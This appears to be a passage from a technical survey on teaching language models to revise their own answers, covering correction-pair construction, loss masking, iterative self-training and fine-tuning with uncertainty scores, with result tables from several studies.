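| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

With Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer made results worse, while revising only the answers selected by the gate improved them. With Llama on GSM8K, gated revision scored 26 points above the first answer but only 0.6 points above revising everything, so a comparison with the first answer alone would greatly overstate the gate's effect. In the two Corr2Cause examples, revising everything worked well and the gate blocked useful revisions. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, this eliminated the entire 27.6-point gain.

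An uncertainty signal predicts whether an answer is wrong, but a gate also has to predict whether revision will improve it. A model may be uncertain and still be wrong after a second attempt, or it may be confidently wrong but correct itself easily when asked to reason about the problem again. Zhang therefore trained gates on the outcomes of past revisions.

Zhang describes the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records do not show that every setting used separate questions to build and test its gate. Any overlap would make the gates look better than they are. Zhang also reports a procedure that selected one of the three policies for each setting, but the selected policy still scored below the model's first answers in 10 of the 82 settings.

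## Building training examples from a model's own wrong answers

Prompts and uncertainty gates don't change a model's parameters, so they can only make better use of its existing ability to revise. Fine-tuning might improve that ability. It requires correction pairs, each with a question and first answer as the input and a revised answer as the target. Developers can easily produce many of these pairs by sampling answers from the model and grading them with an answer key. How they pair and select the samples affects how often the model later changes an answer and how often the change is right.

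### From eight samples to a set of pairs

Suppose a question asks for the price of 12 pens at a shop that sells three for $2. The right answer is $8. A model answers the question eight times at a temperature above zero, so the solutions differ. Five end in $8. Two end in $24 because they charge $2 for every pen, and one ends in $18 because it multiplies 12 by 3 and divides by 2.

A grading program compares each final answer with the key and marks five samples right and three wrong. Any of the three wrong answers can be the first answer, with any of the five right ones as the target. This gives 3 × 5 = 15 fix pairs, which show the model how to replace a wrong answer with a right one. Each of the five right answers also gives a keep pair, in which the same answer is both the first answer and the target. Some developers use a different right solution as the target of a keep pair to discourage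 the model from copying the text.

Besides the question, the first answer and the request to revise it, the input may contain an uncertainty score. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, covers only the revision:

loss = −(log p1 + log p2 + … + log pn)

Here p1 to pn are the probabilities the model assigns to the n target tokens, each given the input and the earlier target tokens. The first answer influences these probabilities, but training does not make the first answer more probable. If the loss covered the whole text, the model would also learn to write the $24 and $18 solutions.

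The number of fix pairs for a question equals the number of right samples times the number of wrong ones. With eight samples, a question gives 16 pairs if four are right, seven if one is right, and none if all are right or all are wrong. Questions of medium difficulty therefore dominate the data unless developers limit the number of pairs per question. If the model never solves a question, developers must leave it out, get a target from another source, or train the model to decline to answer.

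Filtering can also remove near-duplicates. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) groups wrong solutions by their final answer and keeps the shortest in each group. In the pen example, one $24 solution and the $18 solution would remain, leaving ten fix pairs. The method then joins the wrong solutions, some preset remarks and a right solution into one long reasoning text. Keeping one solution per wrong answer covers different kinds of mistakes more evenly, but the data no longer reflect how often the model makes each one.

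All the pairs from one question share the same right answer, so they should not be divided between the training set and the test set. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) avoids this by splitting its corrections by question.

### How the mix affects readiness to change an answer

If developers train on all 15 fix pairs and the five keep pairs, three quarters of the examples replace the first answer. A model that could not tell right answers from wrong ones would reach the lowest loss by changing its answer 75% of the time. A model that can partly tell them apart should combine the evidence in an answer with the share of wrong answers in its training data. By Bayes' rule:

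odds that the answer is wrong = (fix pairs / keep pairs) × (frequency of the evidence in wrong answers / its frequency in right answers)

The ratio of wrong to right answers is 15/5 = 3 in the training data, but 3/5 = 0.6 in the model's actual answers to this question. Suppose a solution includes a check of its result, and such checks are half as common in wrong solutions as in right ones. With the actual ratio, the odds that the answer is wrong are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or a 23% chance. With the training ratio, the odds are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, or a 60% chance, so the model learns to change an answer it should keep. Developers can restore the actual ratio by using each wrong answer in only one fix pair.

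Yang and colleagues, who introduced the confidence level and critique score, tested the effect of the mix with a method called Confidence and Critique Improvement Tuning. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on ordinary questions and answers, on keep pairs, on fix pairs, or on both types of pair. These were the results in percent, with the two scores converted to fix and break rates:

| Task and training data | First answer right | Revised answer right | Fix rate | Break rate |
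|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, ordinary examples | 39.3 | 40.3 | 17.7 | 24.8 |
| GSM8K, keep pairs | 30.3 | 34.2 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| GSM8K, fix pairs | 33.1 | 42.2 | 23.2 | 19.5 |
| GSM8K, both | 36.0 | 44.2 | 18.4 | 10.1 |
| BoolQ, ordinary examples | 63.6 | 63.8 | 42.8 | 24.2 |
| BoolQ, keep pairs | 53.8 | 53.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| BoolQ, fix pairs | 58.8 | 41.5 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| BoolQ, both | 62.4 | 74.0 | 57.8 | 16.3 |

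On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, the model trained only on fix pairs reversed almost every answer, and the model trained only on keep pairs reversed almost none. Neither had learned to judge whether the answer was right. When the model was trained on both types together, revision raised accuracy by 11.6 points. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, training on both types raised accuracy from 51.2% to 55.5%.

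Training on fix pairs did much less damage on GSM8K. A likely reason is that a model can learn to switch its answer to a yes/no question without working through the question, but has to solve a math problem again to reach a new answer. If the first answer was right, solving the problem again will often give the same result.

Yang and colleagues also varied the mix on BoolQ, keeping the total number of examples constant and averaging three runs for each mix. Revised accuracy was highest with about 40% keep pairs. The model's first answers were right roughly 60% of the time, so the best mix had a larger share of fix pairs than the model's share of wrong answers. The best mix may differ on other tasks, so developers need to test for it.

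These results do not show the value of training on a model's own mistakes, because the wrong answers did not come from the model being trained. The GSM8K solutions came from Llama3-8B rather than the Llama2 model in training, and the wrong answers for BoolQ and MMLU were the incorrect options. Training on the pairs alone slightly lowered first-answer accuracy on GSM8K and BoolQ compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the pairs to the ordinary examples gave high accuracy both before and after revision.

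A model can also learn to revise its answers more often without getting better at revising them. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on artificial self-corrections. The model then restarted its answers more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

### Partial answer masking

Some developers want a model to correct itself within a single response. Han, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Model Can Self-Correct*, built about 15,000 training examples for this from two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled several answers with reasoning for each question and graded them against the answer key. After a right answer, the training text continues with a statement that the answer is correct. After a wrong one, it continues with an apology, new reasoning and the right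 option from the key. GPT-3.5 wrote the new reasoning after being told the right answer.

Here the wrong answer is part of the model's response, so ordinary fine-tuning would train the model to produce it. Han and colleagues excluded the wrong answer from the loss, which they call partial answer masking. The loss still covers the verdict and the correction, and it covers the whole response when the first answer is right. These were the results on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions with four options, in percent:

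| Model | Masking | First answer right | Final answer right | First answers the model judged right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuteGPT-7B | Yes | 25.2 | 29.0 | 70.6 |
| CuteGPT-7B | No | 26.0 | 28.2 | 2.0 |
| CuteGPT-13B | Yes | 37.2 | 42.0 | 40.8 |
| CuteGPT-13B | No | 28.6 | 32.4 | 1.6 |
| ChatGLM-6B | Yes | 37.0 | 42.6 | 60.4 |
| ChatGLM-6B | No | 30.2 | 36.0 | 56.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | Yes | 33.8 | 34.0 | 97.2 |
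| Vicuna-13B | No | 32.0 | 31.2 | 89.6 |

Masking mainly protected the accuracy of first answers. ChatGLM's first answers were 6.8 points more accurate with masking than without it, while its gain from revision was similar (5.6 points with masking and 5.8 without). Without masking, both CuteGPT models judged about 98% of their answers to be wrong. Han and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained more wrong first answers than right ones. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the verdicts counted towards the loss with masking too.

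Even with masking, the models were bad at detecting errors in their own answers. The published figures imply that CuteGPT-13B labeled as wrong 60% of its right answers and 59% of its wrong ones. It corrected about 25% of the wrong answers and changed 29% of the right ones to wrong. Accuracy rose only because nearly two thirds of the first answers were wrong.

Llama2-7B, the most accurate of the six models, labeled 99.6% of its own answers correct and did not improve on OpenBookQA. The two Vicuna models also rarely revised their answers. All three were trained with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones, whereas the CuteGPT models had all their parameters updated. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the training method.

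Masking is not always necessary. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on computer-generated mathematical problems. Before each step of a solution, their program had a set chance of inserting a wrong step followed by a marker that retracted it. When that chance was 50%, accuracy averaged 97.5% across the test sets without masking and 97.7% with it, compared with 91.8% after training on the same amount of error-free text.

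The inserted errors were random, so the models did not learn to make many mistakes. Any particular wrong step was rarer than a right one, so a model that chose probable steps still tended to choose right ones. Han and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, however, have only a few wrong options, and wrong first answers outnumbered right ones, so the same wrong answer could appear often in the training text. When the revision is in a separate turn, developers can avoid training the model to give wrong answers by leaving the whole first answer out of the loss.

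### Assembled pairs and successful revisions

In the pen example, the model wrote each target without seeing the wrong answer that it replaces. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, developed an early method for assembling such pairs. They trained a separate model, the corrector, to revise the output of another model, the generator. A value function scores every output, and two outputs form a pair only if the target has a higher value than the first answer. The chance of selecting a pair for training is proportional to:

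exp(α × improvement in value + β × similarity)

α and β set how much improvement and similarity matter. For mathematics, the value is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so every fix pair has the same improvement and only similarity affects the choice. A wrong solution to the pen problem would usually be paired with a right solution that has similar steps. This encourages the corrector to repair the mistake instead of starting again.

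Both the generator and the corrector were versions of GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, and they solved problems by writing short programs. Welleck and colleagues tested the corrector on all answers and, using oracle labels, on wrong answers only. The difference between the two results gives its break rate:

| Problems | First answer right | After revising all answers | After revising only wrong answers | Fix rate | Break rate |
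|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 60.0% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 97.9% | 1.4% |
| Four arithmetic sets | 49.0% | 73.5% | 78.2% | 57.3% | 9.6% |
| GSM8K | 8.6% | 21.3% | 24.2% | 17.1% | 34.5% |

On GSM8K, the corrector broke right answers at twice the rate at which it fixed wrong ones. This is unsurprising because its training data contained no examples of keeping a right answer. Accuracy still more than doubled because so few answers were right to begin with. At the same rates, a generator that started at 70% accuracy would fall to about 51%.

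Removing the requirement that the target be better than the first answer lowered the score on the four arithmetic sets from 78.2% to 62.4%. Choosing randomly among the valid pairs, rather than by similarity, lowered it only to 77.3%.

Another way to build pairs is to have the model revise its answers and keep only the successful attempts. This filter comes from *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which applied it to first answers. The model writes reasoning for each question, and developers keep only the reasoning that leads to the answer in the key. They fine-tune the original model on these examples, use the new model to generate more, and repeat. When the model gets a question wrong, they give it the right answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it, then leave the hint out of the training example. This provides targets for questions that ordinary sampling fails to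 solve, but the model may invent a justification for an answer it could not have found.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built two sets of training examples from the outputs of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One set contained the model's real revisions of wrong answers into right ones, and the other paired wrong answers with separately sampled right ones. They also made a version of each set that added examples where both answers were right.

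Real revisions can refer to the mistake because the model wrote them after seeing it, but they are scarce. Before training, Gemini's first answers were right on 52.6% of competition problems, and its revisions corrected wrong answers on only 4.6%. At these rates, eight attempts with revision would give about 0.4 successful corrections per problem. Eight single answers could be assembled into up to 14 pairs of a wrong answer and a right one per problem on average, with about half the computation. Filtering also cannot distinguish a real correction from a lucky guess, which is a serious weakness on yes/no questions.

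### Where the mistakes and corrections come from

Artificial mistakes are even easier to produce than sampled ones, but training on them may not prepare a model for the errors that models actually make. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* used a program to insert mistakes into a fifth of the training solutions and excluded those mistakes from the loss. On small Sudoku puzzles, a Qwen2.5 model trained this way recognised 94% of artificial errors, but only 8% of the errors made by a version of the model trained on clean solutions.

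On multiplication problems, the program that generated artificial errors could reproduce at least 95% of the real errors exactly. Yet a Gemma model recognized 83% of the artificial errors and only 20% of the real ones. The researchers suggest that real errors depend on their context, so a realistic list of errors is not enough if the program inserts them where the model would not make them. Sampling whole answers from the model preserves this context.

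Developers also have to choose where the corrections come from. Accurate human-written solutions can still be poor targets because their style differs from the model's. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the original GSM8K solutions lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on solutions sampled from the model raised it to 94.6%. This experiment trained the model on first answers, but corrections written in an unfamiliar style pose the same problem.

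A stronger model can supply corrections for questions that the model in training never solves. *Recursive Introspection* (2024) has the current model make several successive attempts, then uses as the target either the best of several new samples from that model or an answer from a more capable one. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) found that, on an arithmetic puzzle, a model's own filtered revisions worked slightly better as training data than answers from GPT-4o or a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A stronger model is therefore most useful when the model's own samples contain no right answer.

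For some tasks, existing labels provide the corrections. In *Can LLMs Learn from Their Mistakes?*, Takahashi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to find names in a text and classify them as people, places and so on. They then examined its errors and generated correction examples from the error patterns and the human labels. Training on both the task and the corrections improved results, mainly by reducing false detections.

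### A separate corrector or repeated training of one model

Developers can use a separate corrector to improve a model they cannot fine-tune. Welleck and colleagues applied their small corrector to an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, which raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 36.8% to 45.0%. Training the corrector on that model's own mistakes raised accuracy only slightly more, to 45.9%. Both results relied on oracle labels, so they don't show the break rate.

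Training a separate corrector also leaves the first answers unchanged, so the mistakes in its training data do not become outdated, but the system must run two models. If one model does both jobs, training it on revisions also changes its first answers, and it may stop making some of the old mistakes and start making new ones. To keep the data current, developers can sample new answers and build new pairs after each round of training.

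New samples also help a separate corrector. Welleck and colleagues added the corrector's revisions to the pool of answers and formed new pairs from them. This raised the GSM8K score from 17.6% to 24.0% with oracle labels.

*Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina, 2025) compared several ways of repeating the process. In each round, a model answers every question, revises its answers and trains on selected revisions. The first answers can come from the original model or the latest one. The filter can accept only revisions that turn a wrong answer into a right one, or also revisions that leave a right answer right. Each round of training can start from the original model or continue from the latest.

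They tested all eight combinations on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini, with 500 factual questions for training and another 500 for testing. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer. The table gives the highest accuracy reached in any round, in percent:

| First answers from | Revisions accepted | Training starts from | Qwen, first | Qwen, revised | Phi, first | Phi, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
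| Original model | Fixes | Original model | 21.2 | 20.8 | 29.4 | 35.4 |
| Original model | Fixes | Latest model | 21.2 | 21.2 | 29.4 | 37.4 |
| Original model | Fixes and keeps | Original model | 21.2 | 19.8 | 29.4 | 34.8 |
| Original model | Fixes and keeps | Latest model | 21.2 | 20.6 | 29.4 | 37.4 |
| Latest model | Fixes | Original model | 24.4 | 23.2 | 35.2 | 38.4 |
| Latest model | Fixes | Latest model | 23.6 | 23.0 | 39.2 | 39.4 |
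| Latest model | Fixes and keeps | Original model | 24.0 | 22.2 | 31.6 | 35.6 |
| Latest model | Fixes and keeps | Latest model | 23.4 | 22.8 | 29.4 | 35.6 |

Taking first answers from the latest version of the model gave the best results for both Phi and Qwen, especially when the filter accepted only fixes. Continuing training from the latest version worked better for Phi, but restarting from the original worked slightly better for Qwen.

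The number of samples also mattered. With one first answer and one revision per question, Qwen produced no successful corrections in the first round, so it had nothing to train on. Qwen benefited most from sampling more first answers, while Phi benefited more from extra revisions of the same answer.

Accepting revisions that kept a right answer never improved the best revised accuracy, although keep pairs were essential in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. One possible reason is that these models started with few right answers to protect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the less selective filter let in noisy examples. The differences could also be due to chance, because each setting had only one run. With 500 test questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 35% is about two points, and reporting the best round on the test questions somewhat inflates every result.

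In the most accurate setting, the accuracy of Phi's first answers rose from 29.4% to 39.2%, although the loss covered only the revisions. Its revised answers reached 39.4%, so almost all of the gain was already present in the first answers. Qwen's best revised accuracy never exceeded its best first-answer accuracy in any setting. Training on corrections therefore improved these models' answers, but much of the improvement was not in their ability to correct themselves.

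### Why the answer key makes this training supervised

Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe their method as using only self-generated data and no external supervision. The model does write all the text, but its reward comes from comparing each answer with a reference answer, which supplies information the model did not have.

The answer key determines what the model learns from the pen example. If someone reversed the eight verdicts, the same samples would give 15 pairs that change $8 to $24 or $18, and three pairs that keep a wrong answer. The model would still have written every word of this data, but training on it would teach the model to replace right answers with wrong ones.

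Zelikman and colleagues point out that their filter approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with a reward of 0 has no effect on the parameters, just as if it had been deleted. Fine-tuning on filtered samples and reinforcement learning can therefore use the same information from the answer key.

Developers therefore need questions with known answers, or another reliable way to grade the samples, such as running tests on a program. A majority vote could replace the answer key for the pen question, because five of the eight samples give the correct answer, $8. But if most of the samples had given $24, the vote would have made that wrong answer the training target.

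## Fine-tuning a model to revise according to an uncertainty score

A correction pair can include an uncertainty score along with the question and the first answer. Training on such pairs is meant to teach the model what a score implies about its answers, so that it keeps most answers with low uncertainty and reconsiders those with high uncertainty. Without this training, including a score in the prompt can make answers worse, as the losses in Grace and Wang's audio experiment suggest. In October 2023, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models to revise their answers given an uncertainty score. Their four token-probability measures separated right from wrong answers about equally well. Few researchers have tried this kind of fine-tuning since.

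### Three kinds of training example

Yang and colleagues worked with SciQ, a set of science exam questions that each have one right answer and several wrong options. They used LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned for conversation. The model wrote five answers to each training question, and the researchers marked each answer right or wrong and computed its uncertainty. Each answer then became the input of one training example, with a target that depended on the verdicts:

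- If the answer was right, the target was the same answer.
- If it was wrong but at least one of the other four was right, the target was a right answer picked at random from the five.
- If all five were wrong, the target was a refusal, in which the model says that it lacks the knowledge to answer.

Suppose a model is asked which part of a flower produces pollen, and answers "the anther" three times and "the stigma" twice. It is also asked for the name of the scientific study of algae, which is phycology, and gets it wrong all five times. These are three of the ten resulting examples, with invented scores from 1 to 100:

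| Question | First answer | Score | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which part of a flower produces pollen? | The anther | 34 | The anther |
| Which part of a flower produces pollen? | The stigma | 78 | The anther |
| What is the scientific study of algae called? | Mycology | 85 | A refusal |

Every sampled answer appears once as a first answer, so the training data contain right and wrong first answers in the same proportion as the model's own output. This avoids having too many pairs in which a wrong first answer is corrected, which can teach a model to change its answers too readily.

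None of the three rules depends on the score, so a wrong answer with a score of 12 gets the same kind of target as one with a score of 95. The model therefore learns to use the score only to the extent that it helps predict the target. If the question and the first answer already show which rule applies, training does not encourage the model to use the score.

Yang and colleagues wanted to train correction without adding new knowledge, so they used the answer key only to mark the model's answers right or wrong. The model is never trained to reproduce a correct answer that it failed to find. However, five samples are a rough test of what a model knows. If each independent sample has a 20% chance of being correct, all five are wrong 33% of the time, and the model then learns to refuse a question it can sometimes answer. With ten samples, this happens 11% of the time.

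### Turning uncertainty into a score from 1 to 100

The raw uncertainty values were very unevenly distributed, and Yang and colleagues judged that putting them directly into the input would confuse the model. They divided the distribution of values in the training set into equal parts and replaced each value with the number of its part. They mention scales of 10, 100 and 1,000 parts but do not compare results. Their published examples use scores up to 100.

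For example, with 10,000 training answers sorted from least to most uncertain, the first 100 would get a score of 1, the next 100 a score of 2, and so on. Intervals of equal width would work less well. If most values lay between 0 and 1 but a few reached 20, each of 100 equal intervals would be 0.2 wide, and most answers would share the five lowest scores. Yang and colleagues do not make clear which division they used, but equal numbers of answers seem more likely. They call the coarsest division "deciles", and the original models had average test scores of 49.3 and 46.1, close to the 50.5 that equal groups would give on the training data.

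On this reading, a score ranks an answer's uncertainty against that of the training answers. A score of 80 means that the answer is more uncertain than about 79% of them, not that it has an 80% chance of being wrong. The model has to learn from fine-tuning how often answers with a given score are wrong.

At test time, the model generates one initial answer to each question. The software computes the uncertainty of that answer and converts it to a score using the cut-off points from the training set. The model then receives the question, its initial answer and the score, and writes a final answer or a refusal. Yang and colleagues chose token probabilities over measures that compare several samples so that one initial answer would be enough.

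### Results on science questions

Yang and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 SciQ questions and averaged five runs. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model directly on the same training set, which produced a model that answered every question. The table shows the results with the log-sum measure, which did best. The last three columns are percentages of all questions:

| Model | Accuracy on answered questions | Right | Wrong | Refused |
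|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, original | 44.5% | 44.5 | 55.5 | 0 |
| LLaMA, ordinary fine-tuning | 66.9% | 66.9 | 33.1 | 0 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned with scores | 77.2% | 68.0 | 20.1 | 11.9 |
| Vicuna, original | 67.1% | 67.1 | 32.9 | 0 |
| Vicuna, ordinary fine-tuning | 84.6% | 84.6 | 15.4 | 0 |
| Vicuna, fine-tuned with scores | 93.6% | 88.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise accuracy on answered questions, which rose by 10.3 points for LLaMA and 9.0 for Vicuna compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Much of this gain came from the models refusing more questions. LLaMA's share of wrong answers fell by 13.0 points, but its share of right answers rose by only 1.1, while refusals rose by 11.9. Vicuna's share of wrong answers fell by 9.4 points, while right answers rose by 3.8 and refusals by 5.6.

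LLaMA's 1.1-point gain could easily be due to chance, because the standard error of a percentage near 68 on 1,000 questions is about 1.5 points. With the other three uncertainty measures, LLaMA answered 66.2–67.0% of all questions correctly, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence that answers improved is stronger for Vicuna, which answered 86.7–87.3% correctly with those measures.

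Refusals are still useful when a wrong answer is worse than none. The comparison is uneven, though, because the ordinarily fine-tuned models could not refuse. A simple alternative would be to let them answer once and withhold the most uncertain answers. To estimate the result, we assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.70, close to the measured value. Withholding 11.9% of LLaMA's answers would then raise accuracy on the rest from 66.9% to about 71%, but lower the share of all questions answered correctly to about 62%. The trained system did better on both measures, so it probably learned more than a threshold. We cannot tell from this estimate whether the extra benefit came from the score.

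The average uncertainty score also fell, from 45.2 to 27.6 for LLaMA and from 44.0 to 21.4 for Vicuna. Yang and colleagues point out that accuracy rose at the same time. Still, lower uncertainty after revision is weak evidence that the answers improved. In *Confidence-guided Refinement Reasoning for Zero-shot Question Answering* (2025), adding related questions and answers to the input raised the average confidence of refined answers by 0.11, while accuracy fell by 0.3%.

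### Limits of the experiment

Yang and colleagues used only one dataset, SciQ, and chose questions with a single clear answer so that uncertainty would reflect the model's knowledge rather than ambiguity in the question. The results may not carry over to long answers or mathematical reasoning, where a single score has to cover many steps.

The sampling temperature was 0.001, which is almost the same as always picking the most probable token. At this temperature, if one token has a probability of 50.5% and the only other has 49.5%, the model would pick the less probable one about once in 500 million attempts. The five answers to a question should therefore be nearly identical, and either all correct or all incorrect. That would leave many examples of keeping an answer or refusing to answer, but very few of replacing a wrong answer with a right one. However, the published examples show different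 answers to the same question, so something else must have varied, perhaps the search procedure or the prompt. How much the models were trained to correct answers is hard to judge without the number of training examples of each kind.

Yang and colleagues also exclude confident errors, which are wrong answers with low uncertainty, from the method's scope. They attribute these errors to missing knowledge and argue that revision based on uncertainty cannot correct them. The exclusion is large, because with an AUROC of 0.70, a randomly chosen wrong answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right answer about 30% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that rewording a question could reveal some confident errors, because the model's answers to such questions often change with the wording.

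### How to tell whether the model uses the score

The method differs from ordinary fine-tuning in that the model sees its first answer, gets a second attempt, learns to refuse and receives an uncertainty score. Any of these changes could have produced the gains. Confidence and Critique Improvement Tuning, a method from a different group also cited as Yang and colleagues, raised accuracy on yes/no questions by 11.6 points through revision without an uncertainty score. Kumar and colleagues, who also used no score, found that fine-tuning on corrections made the model change fewer correct answers to wrong ones when revising.

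Four controls could separate the effect of the score from the rest:

| Control | Procedure | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No score | Train and test the same reviser without the number | Does the score add anything to learning to revise and refuse? |
| Constant score | Give every answer a score of 50 | Does the extra text matter, regardless of the value? |
| Shuffled scores | Reassign the real scores at random among the answers, in training and testing | Does it matter that each score belongs to its answer? |
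| Altered scores | Train with real scores, then change them at test time | Does the trained model respond to the number? |

Suppose ordinary fine-tuning gives 67% accuracy, a reviser with shuffled scores gives 75%, and one with real scores gives 77%. Then eight points of the ten-point gain come from learning to revise and refuse, and two come from the information in the scores. Shuffling is a stricter control than leaving the score out because it keeps the same scores at the same frequencies and removes only their connection to the answers.

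Altering the scores shows whether a model responds to them, but not whether the response is useful. *ReFIne* (2025) runs a similar test in the opposite direction by corrupting a model's written reasoning, keeping its final answer, and asking for its confidence again. Confidence fell for both right and wrong answers, which shows that it depended on the reasoning and not just on the answer.

Yang and colleagues report none of these four controls. Their best evidence that the score matters comes from comparing the four uncertainty measures. For LLaMA, ranking the measures by AUROC gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy on answered questions, which would happen by chance one time in 24. For Vicuna, the two rankings differed only in the order of the two weakest measures. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if the models had ignored the scores. But accuracy differed little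 between measures, by at most 3.4 points for LLaMA and 2.3 for Vicuna.

### A high score as an order to change the answer

A model might also wrongly treat a high uncertainty score as an instruction to change its answer. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) warns of a similar risk in prompting, where overly directive correction prompts may lead a model to follow the instruction blindly instead of reasoning. Its method used neutral wording to request a correction when confidence in a step fell below 0.5, and produced slight overall gains.

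Fine-tuning could create the same problem even if the prompt is neutral. Suppose 60% of the training answers with scores above 90 are wrong. A model that has no other way to tell which of these answers are right should learn to keep such an answer with 40% probability. If the software always picks the most probable response, the model may abandon every answer in this group, including the right ones.

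Refusals have an extra advantage in this situation because they all use much the same words. Their probability is concentrated on one response, while the probability of a corrected answer is spread over several candidates. This might explain why Yang and colleagues observed that their model sometimes refused a question with a high uncertainty score even though it had the knowledge to answer.

The published examples suggest that the uncertainty score alone did not determine whether Vicuna kept its answer, corrected it or refused to answer. When asked what type of response the nervous system generates to a stimulus, Vicuna refused after giving an answer with a score of 85 but corrected one with a score of 91. It also kept the answer "a motor response", which had a score of 63, but refused a question about magnetic poles after giving an answer with a score of only 59. These few cases rule out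 a fixed threshold, but they would also fit a model that did not use the score.

A direct test would attach an uncertainty score of 95 to a set of right answers and a set of wrong ones. If the model changes both equally often, it is treating the score as an instruction to revise. If it changes mainly the wrong ones, it is using the score as a reason to check.

### Scores over several rounds

In *SGIC*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) applied uncertainty scores to question answering from retrieved documents. Their main test was HotpotQA, this time with ten passages per question, at least two of them relevant. The model sees the same passages in every round, so revision adds no new outside evidence.

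The procedure gives both documents and answers uncertainty scores. To score a document, the model answers the question from that document alone, and a low probability for the answer gives the document a high score. To score an answer based on all the documents, the software multiplies the token probabilities and rescales the product so that an average answer gets 50. The printed formula gives confident answers high scores, which contradicts the rest of the method, so it probably omits a step. The model then receives the documents, its earlier answers and all their scores, and answers again. After up to five rounds, the software selects the answer with the lowest uncertainty.

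To build the training set, Chen and colleagues ran this procedure on questions with known answers until the model answered correctly or reached the limit. They discarded the questions it never got right. For the rest, they used the last input, including its full history of answers and scores, as a training input. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they included no refusals among the training targets, so the model always gives an answer.

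On 7,405 HotpotQA questions, Llama2-7B-Chat produced these results:

| Version | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.1% |
| Revision without scores | 71.8% |
| Revision with answer scores | 76.2% |
| Revision with answer and document scores | 77.2% |
| Same, with document scores from a separate relevance model | 75.4% |
| Same, with perfect scores | 85.7% |

The increase from 71.8% without scores to 76.2% with them does not isolate the effect of the model reading the scores, because the rule for selecting the final answer also changed. The software could use the scores to select the least uncertain answer from all the rounds, but without them it took the answer that the model repeated in the second round. Some or all of the 4.4 points could therefore come from better selection. To separate the two effects, researchers could hide the scores from the model but still use them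 to select the final answer.

The document scores are better evidence that the model read the numbers, because the software did not use them to select an answer. Adding them raised accuracy by one point, while adding scores from the separate relevance model instead lowered it by 0.8 points. The differences are small but suggest that the source of the numbers matters.

To test perfect scores, Chen and colleagues assigned 0–20 to right answers and relevant documents, and 80–100 to wrong answers and irrelevant documents. These oracle labels also identify the passages that contain the answer. The result of 85.7% shows how much performance could improve with better scores, but not what real scores achieve. After one round of revision, the real scores had an AUROC of 0.684, about as weak as in the SciQ experiment.

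Chen and colleagues report that revision corrected 1,440 answers and failed to correct 1,080. If these were all the wrong first answers, the fix rate was 57%, and the final accuracy implies that revision made about 600 right answers wrong, a break rate of 12%. In 693 of the failures, the model kept a wrong answer and became less uncertain about it. Repeated revision can thus make the model more confident in a wrong answer, and the lower uncertainty score then makes that answer less likely to be revised.

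The method also helped on other tasks. A model trained on HotpotQA reached 76.5% on Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google searches, compared with 58.7% for an ordinarily fine-tuned model that answered five times. On GSM8K, where the method scored each reasoning step instead of each document, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.1%. Some of the benefit does not require training, since GPT-4o improved from 73.7% to 76.5% on HotpotQA without fine-tuning.

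Chen and colleagues must be using a looser definition of "exact match" than usual. They also report F1, which gives full credit for an exact match and partial credit for overlapping words, so the average F1 should never be lower than the exact-match score. For GPT-4o, however, F1 was 70.8% and exact match was 76.5%. The looser definition makes the absolute figures hard to compare with those of other studies.

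### Scores given before the first answer

Other researchers have trained models to use uncertainty in their first answer to a question. In *UAlign*, Xue, Mi and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.2, with a different worked example in each prompt. They then computed the share of answers that matched the answer key, which they call confidence, and the semantic entropy of the ten answers. If all ten were wrong, they made a refusal the training target. At test time, two further models predict the confidence and entropy from the question alone, and the main model receives these predictions before it answers.

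Xue and colleagues trained the main model with reinforcement learning and removed each number in turn. Their precision measure is the share of known questions that the model answers correctly, where a question counts as known if at least one sampled answer was right. These were the averages over three datasets, including SciQ:

| Numbers in the input | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence and semantic entropy | 70.7% | 70.8% |
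| Confidence only | 70.2% | 68.4% |
| Semantic entropy only | 67.5% | 65.5% |
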